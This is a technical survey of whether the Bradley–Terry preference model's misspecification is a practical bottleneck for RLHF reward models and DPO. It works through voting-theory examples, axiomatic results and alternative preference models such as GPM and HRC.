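# Whether Bradley–Terry misspecification is a practical bottleneck for RLHF

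## The Bradley–Terry assumption and the ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to what people like. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and training then pushes the language model toward answers that score well. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in building chat models, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most developers turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have long used to rate chess players and sports teams. The formula is an idealization, and human preferences violate its assumptions, but it is much less settled how much this matters in practice.

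### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. At this stage, researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

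The Bradley–Terry model links the annotators' choices to the scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

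To fit the reward model, the developer minimizes a loss over all the comparisons. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Minimizing the average loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

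The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that chases its scores without limit drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. So the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from the new policy π, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. Define π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π* itself, or in short

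π ∝ π₀·exp(r/β).

Because of the division by β, small errors in score gaps can become large errors in behavior when β is low. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, and one scores 0.5 higher than the other, which corresponds to people preferring it 62% of the time. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 1.65 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as often at β = 0.1.

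Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model, still assumes that human choices follow Bradley–Terry. It solves the last formula for r, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Why the assumption is stronger than a consistent ranking

Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. A consistent ranking only requires that they pick A over C more than half the time, but Bradley–Terry requires an exact percentage. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the log-odds add and the odds multiply. Odds of 70 to 30 are about 2.33 to 1, and squaring them gives about 5.44 to 1, or 84.5%. If people actually pick A over C 75% or 90% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

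The converse also holds, so assuming Bradley–Terry is equivalent to assuming that log-odds add. Hamilton and colleagues credit Good, in 1955, with deriving the model from the requirement that odds multiply. We can pick one response as a reference and define every other response's score as its log-odds against that reference. If log-odds add, the log-odds between any two responses equal the difference of their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

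*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes weaker consistency conditions than Bradley–Terry's. Under weak stochastic transitivity, A must beat C at least half the time. Under the strong form, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher, so at least 70% of the time here. Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong form but is stricter, allowing only 84.5%. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) places it in a family of models that use a fixed curve to convert score gaps into probabilities. The Thurstone model, also in this family, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and would put A over C at 85.3%. The exact curve therefore hardly matters compared with the assumption that one score per response accounts for every comparison.

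Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, write that analysts rarely check the Bradley–Terry assumption, that violations are common, and that their own tests found substantial misfit in real data where earlier work had missed it. Their finding is about paired comparisons in general, so the size of the misfit in RLHF data has to be measured separately.

### Four failures

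The Bradley–Terry model is misspecified when no reward function reproduces the true preference probabilities under its formula. The model may predict the wrong odds for some comparisons, or the preferences may form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Either can happen when annotators have different preferences or when the labeling interface influences their choices.

Bradley–Terry can get the odds wrong even when it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C only 75%, perhaps because A and C are so different that they are hard to compare. Any scores in the order A, B, C still identify the majority's favorite in every pair, but with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives probabilities of about 66%, 66% and 79%. The four-point errors don't affect which response scores highest, but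 at β = 0.1 they make the optimal policy favor A over C about ten times as strongly as a score gap matching the true odds would. The fit can also rank the responses wrongly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point to an example by Bertrand and colleagues in which a consistent ranking exists but the fitted scores don't match it. This can happen because the fit follows each response's average win rate (its Borda score) rather than the majority preference in each pair.

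Cycles are the better-known failure. In a population of three equal groups, one group might rank three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, and the best fit with equal data on each pair is a three-way tie. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, ties aside, scores that get every majority right exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They require a reward model only to order the responses correctly, so a population can meet their condition and still violate Bradley–Terry, as the 70–70–75 example does.

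Liu and colleagues simulated ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of them produce a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and they conclude that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a single cycle among thousands of responses may involve only responses that the policy would never produce. Also, in the model behind their more general result, the probability that a randomly drawn person ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The cycles in that model come from counting the votes of a fixed panel of annotators, which by chance may not mirror the population it was drawn from.

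The word "cyclic" causes some confusion in this literature, because a paper that reports a cyclic component has found a departure from additivity, which may or may not include an actual cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem from game theory that splits log-odds uniquely into a difference of scores and a cyclic remainder. In the 70–70–75 example, with equal weight on each response, the log-odds of A over B are 0.65 from the scores plus a remainder of 0.20. The log-odds of B over C split the same way, and those of A over C are 1.30 minus 0.20. The cyclic remainder isn't zero, even though the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

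Pooling annotators can break the assumption even if each of them obeys it. Suppose half the annotators pick A over B 90% of the time and have no preference between B and C. Bradley–Terry then implies that they pick A over C 90% of the time. The other half have no preference between A and B and pick B over C 90% of the time, so they also pick A over C 90% of the time. In the pooled data, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, but Bradley–Terry implies 84.5% for the last figure given the first two. The two halves don't disagree about which response is best, but the mismatch still arises because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging scores. The cycle above is a more extreme mixture, in which each of the three groups has a perfectly consistent ranking. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from a similar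 case that a developer would have to train on one person's comparisons and discard the rest to keep the assumption valid. *MiCRo* (2025) instead models the population as several Bradley–Terry subgroups, with weights that depend on the prompt.

Finally, judgments can depend on how the options are presented. For example, someone may pick A over B in a direct choice but rate B higher on a numerical scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws several such effects, including this one, from behavioral science.

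### Errors that have nothing to do with the assumption

A reward model can also be wrong because the network is too small, there is too little data, or training is too short. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) separates two approximations: representing pairwise preferences as single scores, and using a network trained on finite data to score unfamiliar responses. More data, more parameters and better training can reduce the error from the second, but not from the first. Even with unlimited size and unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model could not output the preference probabilities 70%, 70% and 75%.

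A reward model can also make mistakes when the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider a single pair of near-synonymous responses, one of which people always prefer. One pair can't violate additivity. But a neural network tends to give near-synonyms nearly equal scores, so it can rank the pair the wrong way round even when its loss is very close to the lowest it could reach. Dropping Bradley–Terry would not by itself fix this. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a reward model's mistakes alone whether misspecification caused them.

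### What would make it a practical bottleneck

The Bradley–Terry assumption is false, but the formula can still be useful. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. Misspecification is a practical bottleneck only if removing it should improve results by an amount worth caring about. Three tests make this criterion concrete.

The most direct test is whether a model without the assumption predicts new human choices better. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the same response as the annotator, but accuracy doesn't capture some of the errors the assumption causes. In the 70–70–75 example, a perfect model of the probabilities matches the annotator's choice 71.7% of the time, and so does any set of scores that ranks the responses in the right order. Distinguishing between them requires a measure that evaluates the predicted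 probabilities themselves.

A better predictor also has to yield a better policy, which must be tested separately because training leads the policy to responses that the comparison data may not cover. Huang and colleagues test their preference model on a reward-model benchmark and then separately test the policies they train with it. Even a clear win for the new policy could come entirely from a change of goal rather than a better model of human preference. Methods that drop Bradley–Terry often replace the goal of a high average score with that of a high chance of beating other policies, and these goals can favor different policies even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce the worst response twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best responses gives the highest average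 score (0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the middle one), but always giving the middle response beats that mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99.

The last test is whether fixing the assumption yields a large gain compared with other fixes that take the same effort. Lambert, writing about the many variants of DPO, some of which drop Bradley–Terry, judges that the choice among them matters far less than the initial model and the data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes in the labels did not depend on the formula that later turned them into scores, though they may not lead to a better policy.

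## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when the assumption is false

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry formula to preferences that violate it still gets a score for every response and sees no sign of a problem during fitting. In the simplest case, these scores rank responses by Borda score, which can put a response first even though most people prefer a different one.

### What the fit preserves

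Take one prompt with several responses, and allow each response any score at all. Write p_ij for the share of people who prefer response i to response j, and n_ij for the number of times annotators compare the two. Summed over pairs, the loss is

L = −Σ n_ij [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − p_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Each pair that includes response i contributes n_ij(σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij) to the derivative for r_i, so the best fit satisfies

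Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n_ij p_ij.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the actual number. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore matches every response's total wins exactly, even when the assumption is false. It can still be badly wrong about individual pairs, as long as its errors for each response cancel out.

The model can lose a lot of information this way. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). With nine responses, it has to represent 36 probabilities using 8 score differences. The same paper cites a result that makes this reduction seem less arbitrary. Of all the sets of pair probabilities with the same average win rates, Bradley–Terry's has the highest total entropy, so it assumes the least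 beyond those averages.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the same fit as a projection. It proves that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth, under a measure of closeness that depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

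The Bradley–Terry assumption can be made to hold exactly by drawing winners and losers independently from two separate generators, such as a strong model and a weak one. A response's score is then the log of how many times likelier the winners' generator is to produce it than the losers' generator. This score indicates which generator probably wrote the response, so its usefulness depends on the choice of generators.

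### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Now suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The counts cancel, leaving

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j p_ij, with j running over the other responses.

The right side is the Borda score times the number of opponents. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each response were also compared with itself, makes the left side a sum over the same list of scores for every response. Only r_i then differs between responses. The sum rises with r_i, so the response with the higher fitted score always has the higher Borda score.

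Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF reward models, assuming unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. They added a small penalty on large scores, because the best-fitting score for a response that wins every comparison would otherwise be infinite.

A small example shows how the Borda order can go against the majority. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 5% rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the Borda sums are

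- A: 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20
- B: 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35
- C: 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45

so B ranks first. Solving the equations gives r_B − r_A ≈ 0.22 and r_A − r_C ≈ 1.13. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 56% of the time, when the truth is 40%. It also predicts 76% for A over C (truth: 60%) and 79% for B over C (truth: 95%). All three errors are about 16 points, and with only three responses they have to be equal, because each response's two errors must cancel.

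The majority preferences here contain no cycle. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would match every majority, but maximum likelihood does not choose scores in that order. This mistake lowers accuracy, as the fitted scores match an annotator's choice in 65% of comparisons, against 71.7% for scores in the order A, B, C. It is barely visible in the training loss, where the best fit improves on the best scores that tie A with B by only about 0.003 per comparison.

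B may not be the wrong answer. A is the favorite of 60% of people and the last choice of the other 40%, while 95% of people rank B first or second, so many developers would rather ship B. Borda count is a respectable voting rule. The main concern is that developers who adopt it by fitting a reward model may not know they have chosen a voting rule.

Another natural goal is to rank responses by how much people value them on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit does this when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (under a mild condition on that distribution). It can fail when some responses divide people more than others. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1, except that options above 0.8 were worth either double or nothing, with equal odds. This didn't change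 the averages, but the learned scores followed the Borda order, in which the option with the highest average value, 1.0, ties with one worth 0.45. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a more flexible preference model wouldn't solve the problem.

### When some pairs appear more often than others

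Real datasets don't compare every pair equally often, and under misspecification the mix of pairs changes the answer. With the same population as before, different collection plans give these fits:

| Comparisons collected | Fitted order | Predicted chance that B beats A (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | B, A, C | 56% |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | A, B, C | 49% |
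| No A–B comparisons | B, A, C | 93% |
| No B–C comparisons | A, then B and C tied | 40% |

If Bradley–Terry were true, all four plans would lead to the same scores, given enough data. Here, the third plan leads the model to predict the wrong winner between A and B with near-certainty, because it has to infer that result from how each does against C. Under the last plan, the model predicts A against B exactly but gives B a 50% chance of beating C, when B actually wins 95% of the time.

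In RLHF the responses usually come from the starting model. If annotators compare two independent samples from it, each pair appears in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities. The argument for the Borda order still holds with these weights, so the fitted score ranks a response by its chance of beating a random sample from the starting model. In the example, A comes first only if C makes up less than two ninths of the samples. B leads because it beats C by a wide margin, which matters less when C is rare. A better starting model, or a filter that removes weak responses before annotation, would therefore fix this mistake without changing the formula.

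A developer could also remove the dependence on pair counts directly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about ranking language models, defines Bradley–Terry scores by a least-squares fit to the log-odds with equal weight on every pair. These scores have a fixed meaning even when the assumption is false, but in the example they still predict that B beats A 64% of the time. Computing them also requires estimating every pair's win probability, which RLHF datasets rarely allow.

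### The defense from one label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well if its reward models break basic rules of voting theory. Their answer starts from the fact that developers typically collect only one label for each pair of responses, since a second would double the cost. Annotators may still compare many responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI asked them to rank between four and nine.

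Xiao and colleagues prove that if every pair of responses has exactly one label, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. It also recovers the full ranking if the labels have no cycles. Both results follow because the fit orders responses by Borda sum. With one label per pair, each observed win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda sum is its number of wins. A Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins, and every other response has fewer because it lost to the winner.

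The result also extends to pairs with several labels. If the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority verdict, the fit ranks responses by how many others each beats by majority, known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first, as the majority prefers.

The theorems are correct, but they apply to the winner among the collected labels. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the example. Then A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both 38% of the time, C wins both 2% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 24% of the time. The fit puts the response that won twice in first place, and that is B slightly more often than A. If one person labels all three pairs, the fit ranks that person's favorite first, which is A 60% of the time. Majority votes help but need many labels.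 A five-person vote still gets a 60–40 comparison wrong 32% of the time.

Voting also throws away the margins. A's 60% win over B and B's 95% win over C become identical labels, so a policy trained on the result has no way to know that one preference is nearly universal and the other is contested. (Xiao and colleagues also propose a different goal, preference matching, under which the policy would reproduce such splits.)

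A bigger difference between the theorem and an actual reward model is that the theorem treats one prompt at a time and lets each response have its own freely chosen score. A neural network can't set scores this way because it has to score responses that nobody has labeled. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, far too few to estimate each score separately. The network can still estimate scores because it gives similar scores to similar text.

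Suppose the training data contains a thousand paraphrases of one question, each with its own versions of A, B and C and one label per pair. If the network treats the paraphrases alike, it is in effect trained on data in which A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 95%. Using single labels removed the conflict within each prompt, but pooling the prompts brings back both the conflict and the Borda order. A network that memorized every label separately would satisfy the theorem but be useless on new prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw objectives blend in this way when they trained one reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, although each pair had a single label. How much pooling happens between ordinary prompts has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

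### When the reward model can't give every response its own score

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in a fixed set of features can violate two standards from voting theory, even with complete rankings from every annotator and equal numbers of comparisons. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. The proof also covers other convex losses, including hinge loss.

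The counterexample reduces to three responses, X, Y and Z, whose two features have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators value both features equally, so they rank the responses X, Y, Z. The others want as little of the first feature as possible, so they rank them Z, Y, X. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The first feature alone produces this spacing, so the second gets no weight.

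We now add a near-copy of each response, with Z′ at (−0.01, 0.02). Every annotator prefers Z′ to Z, the larger group because its total is higher and the smaller group because its first feature is lower. But the copies are so close to the originals that they barely change the fit, which still rewards the first feature and gives almost no weight to the second. The fitted model therefore ranks Z above Z′.

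This unanimity failure couldn't happen if each response had its own free score and all pairs were compared equally often. If everyone ranks Z′ above Z, then Z′ also beats every third response at least as often as Z does, so its Borda score is higher. The failure therefore requires a reward model with too little capacity. Majority-vote labels don't fix it either. Ge and colleagues prove that these labels restore majority consistency for linear rewards, but that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. Xiao and colleagues get both properties from the same labels because they don't restrict the scores. Ge and colleagues also construct a linear rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top. At each step, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place next without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most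 majority wins.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why the failure occurs. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, because a confident prediction is badly wrong for one side. This roughly fixes a limit on the size of the model's weights. Within that limit, comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on the weights, so the model can fail to reflect a tiny difference that everyone agrees on.

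Real reward models are linear only in their last layer, and training usually adjusts the layers underneath, but this added flexibility does not guarantee that the unanimity failure disappears. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can still occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. They build each counterexample to defeat a particular capacity, however. The one for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed responses, or eight for degree 2, and a more flexible reward could fit those eight. The theorem does not establish how often ordinary text falls into such an arrangement.

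Under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared items all have the same length and cover all directions uniformly. It can still contradict majority preferences.

There is a little evidence from real preferences. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) trained linear rewards with a penalty for contradicting majority or unanimous verdicts. On *Machine Deliberation*, a dataset with labels from individual annotators, these rewards produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. So some of the Bradley–Terry fit's violations were avoidable without a more complex reward, though a reduction of about a sixth is modest. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect parameter value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which they say can be corrected without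 changing the result.

### Does only the ranking matter?

Sun and colleagues defend imperfect reward models on other grounds. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score needs only scores that rank the responses correctly. They call this property order consistency. On this view, the developer doesn't need the exact probabilities that Bradley–Terry is meant to predict.

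They propose a simpler alternative, which splits each comparison into two examples, one labeled "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. The method is practical because any standard classifier will work, but it has the same problem in the A/B/C example. A classifier trained on equal numbers of comparisons learns win rates of 60% for A, 67.5% for B and 22.5% for C, which is the Borda order again. If some responses face weaker opponents than others, the classifier may do worse, because it doesn't take the opponent into account.

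Sun and colleagues also assume that each response has a true score and that annotators become more reliable as the gap between two scores grows. Under that assumption, if A is better than B and B beats C 95% of the time, then A must beat C at least 95% of the time. This rules out the example, where A beats C only 60% of the time. Order consistency is therefore a good answer to the concern that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, but it doesn't address the doubt that each response has a single score.

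Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 runs across six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning), two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and a range of annotation budgets and error rates. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement with the original reward model. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry and were more robust to noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

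The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly. They chose between responses with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the gap in the original model's scores and β here controls how reliable the annotators are. Misspecification therefore can't explain the classifiers' advantage. The explanation is probably their tolerance of noise, and a similar advantage could appear in any experiment that swaps one loss for another.

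Comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing two responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were close in quality.

The ranking argument is also weaker for reinforcement learning than for picking the best of several samples, because the optimal policy depends on the sizes of the score gaps as well as their order. Suppose the starting model produces three responses equally often and β = 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy produces the top response 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, which have the same order, the figure is 94%. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that rewards with higher variance train language models more effectively, which is another reason to care about more than the order.

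### A different kind of misspecification in DPO

In this literature, "misspecified" can also mean that the policy cannot represent the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that human choices follow Bradley–Terry perfectly and show that DPO can fail anyway. DPO's implicit reward is β·log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. If the policy could be any distribution over responses, it could represent any reward. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to express the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, and which reward is closest again depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

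Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy starts out uniform and has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the middle response only by lowering that of the best one, or the reverse. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO correctly learns that the middle one is better, but raising its probability makes the best response less likely. At β = 1, the best response falls from 33% of outputs to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most of the comparisons had been between the best and middle responses, DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction. Training against an accurate reward model would also have avoided the failure, because that procedure optimizes the objective over all available policies, including the starting one.

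Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each training response. A penalty steers these corrections toward the parts of the reward that the policy can't express. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. A DPO variant called IPO, which drops the Bradley–Terry formula, reached 31.7%.

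Gopalan and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry formula throughout, so the 12-point gain over DPO can't have come from a better account of human preferences. That gain also makes DPO an awkward baseline for testing the assumption, because a method that drops Bradley–Terry and beats DPO may have done so by loosening the limits on the policy's implied reward.

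## How models without the Bradley–Terry assumption work

A developer who drops the Bradley–Terry formula has to replace both the model that predicts preferences and the training goal, since responses no longer have scores to maximize. The two can be chosen separately, because several of the training methods below need only win probabilities, which a Bradley–Terry model can also supply.

### Reading both responses together

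The most direct general preference model takes the prompt and both responses as a single text and outputs the probability that people prefer the first response. Its output for A against C doesn't depend on its outputs for the other pairs, so it can predict 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C, or a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. PairRM, a small model of this kind with 0.4 billion parameters, joins the texts with separator markers and puts a classifier on top. Munos and colleagues prompt a language model to choose the better of two summaries, and train it so that its raw output for one chosen token is the log-odds of the preference.

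The mix of collected pairs also affects this design less than it affects a Bradley–Terry fit. With unlimited data and capacity, a pairwise model learns the share of people who prefer the first response in each pair it is trained on, whatever other pairs are in the dataset. In the earlier example, where 40% of people prefer B to A, it would learn 40% under every collection plan that includes that pair. If the plan leaves the pair out, the model has to extrapolate from similar text, and with finite data its predictions again depend partly on which pairs were collected.

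In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to remove two practical drawbacks of pairwise models. The first is sensitivity to the order of the responses. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. It might give A a 65% chance of winning when A comes first and only 55% when A comes second. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Averaging both orders fixes this but requires a second call to the model.

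The other drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 model calls, or twice that if each pair is compared in both orders. This hardly matters for the five responses per prompt that some training methods use, but it makes a full comparison of 500 candidates impractical.

| Design | Each call reads | Each call outputs | Calls for 5 responses | Calls for 500 |
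|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | one response | a score | 5 | 500 |
| Pairwise model | two responses | a probability | 10 | 124,750 |
| GPM | one response | a vector | 5 | 500 |
| HRC | one response | a score and a vector | 5 | 500 |

### GPM: a vector in place of a score

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model (GPM) reads one response at a time, as a reward model does, but gives it a short list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, response i gets a point (a_i, b_i) in the plane. The log-odds that people prefer i to j are

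s(i ≻ j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j, and P(i ≻ j) = σ(s(i ≻ j)).

The product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping i and j flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add to 100% and order can't affect the prediction. Larger versions split 2k coordinates into k planes and add the products from each plane. Once the network has produced the K vectors, comparing all the pairs takes little arithmetic.

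Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response has b = 1, so the formula becomes s(i ≻ j) = a_i − a_j, a difference of scores.

Letting b vary makes cycles possible. For vectors of length 1, the product equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so a response beats whatever lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. Then

s(A ≻ B) = s(B ≻ C) = s(C ≻ A) = sin 120° ≈ 0.87,

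and σ(0.87) is about 70%. Each response beats the next 70% of the time, all the way round. No scores can do this, because score differences around a loop always sum to zero, while these log-odds sum to 2.6.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any even number n of responses, vectors with n coordinates can reproduce every possible set of log-odds. They tested versions with two to eight coordinates, so the largest could in principle fit any preferences among eight responses to a prompt. The theorem allows each response any vector, but a network must compute the vector from that response's text alone. A pairwise model processes both responses together, so it can compare two proofs at the exact line where they diverge, which may matter when responses are long and nearly identical.

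The working version also scales each vector to length 1, and a separate component uses the prompt to set each plane's weight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes may come to represent different qualities, such as correctness or style. The loss divides the log-odds by a temperature, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1, following the GPM settings. At that temperature, the three vectors above would represent preferences of 99.98% instead of 70%.

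Once the length is fixed, the rescaled GPM with only two coordinates no longer contains Bradley–Terry exactly, because the sines of two angles don't add up to the sine of their sum. It can come close by placing all the responses in a narrow arc and scaling up the scores. With four coordinates, the second pair can take up the remaining length, so the match is exact again for scores within a limited range.

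### HRC: a score plus a vector

Huang and colleagues argue that GPM has trouble when three flawed responses form a cycle and a fourth response beats all of them. A GPM with two coordinates places responses in a plane, where each one beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If the fourth response beats the other three, they must all lie within that half circle. But among responses within a half circle, the most clockwise one beats the rest, so they can't form a cycle, and a GPM with two coordinates can't represent this case.

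Four coordinates are enough to represent a three-way cycle and an option D that beats every member of it. In one plane, the three members of the cycle sit at 120° intervals and D sits at the center, where it has no effect. In the other plane, all three members sit at 0° and D sits at −90°, so D beats each of them by sin 90° = 1.

Huang and colleagues go further and claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response like D that beats every member. Their proof does not establish this, because it only shows that no vector for D works when the cycle's members have the same angles in every plane. Longer vectors in a single plane would give exactly the same log-odds within the cycle, leaving the other planes available to represent D's wins.

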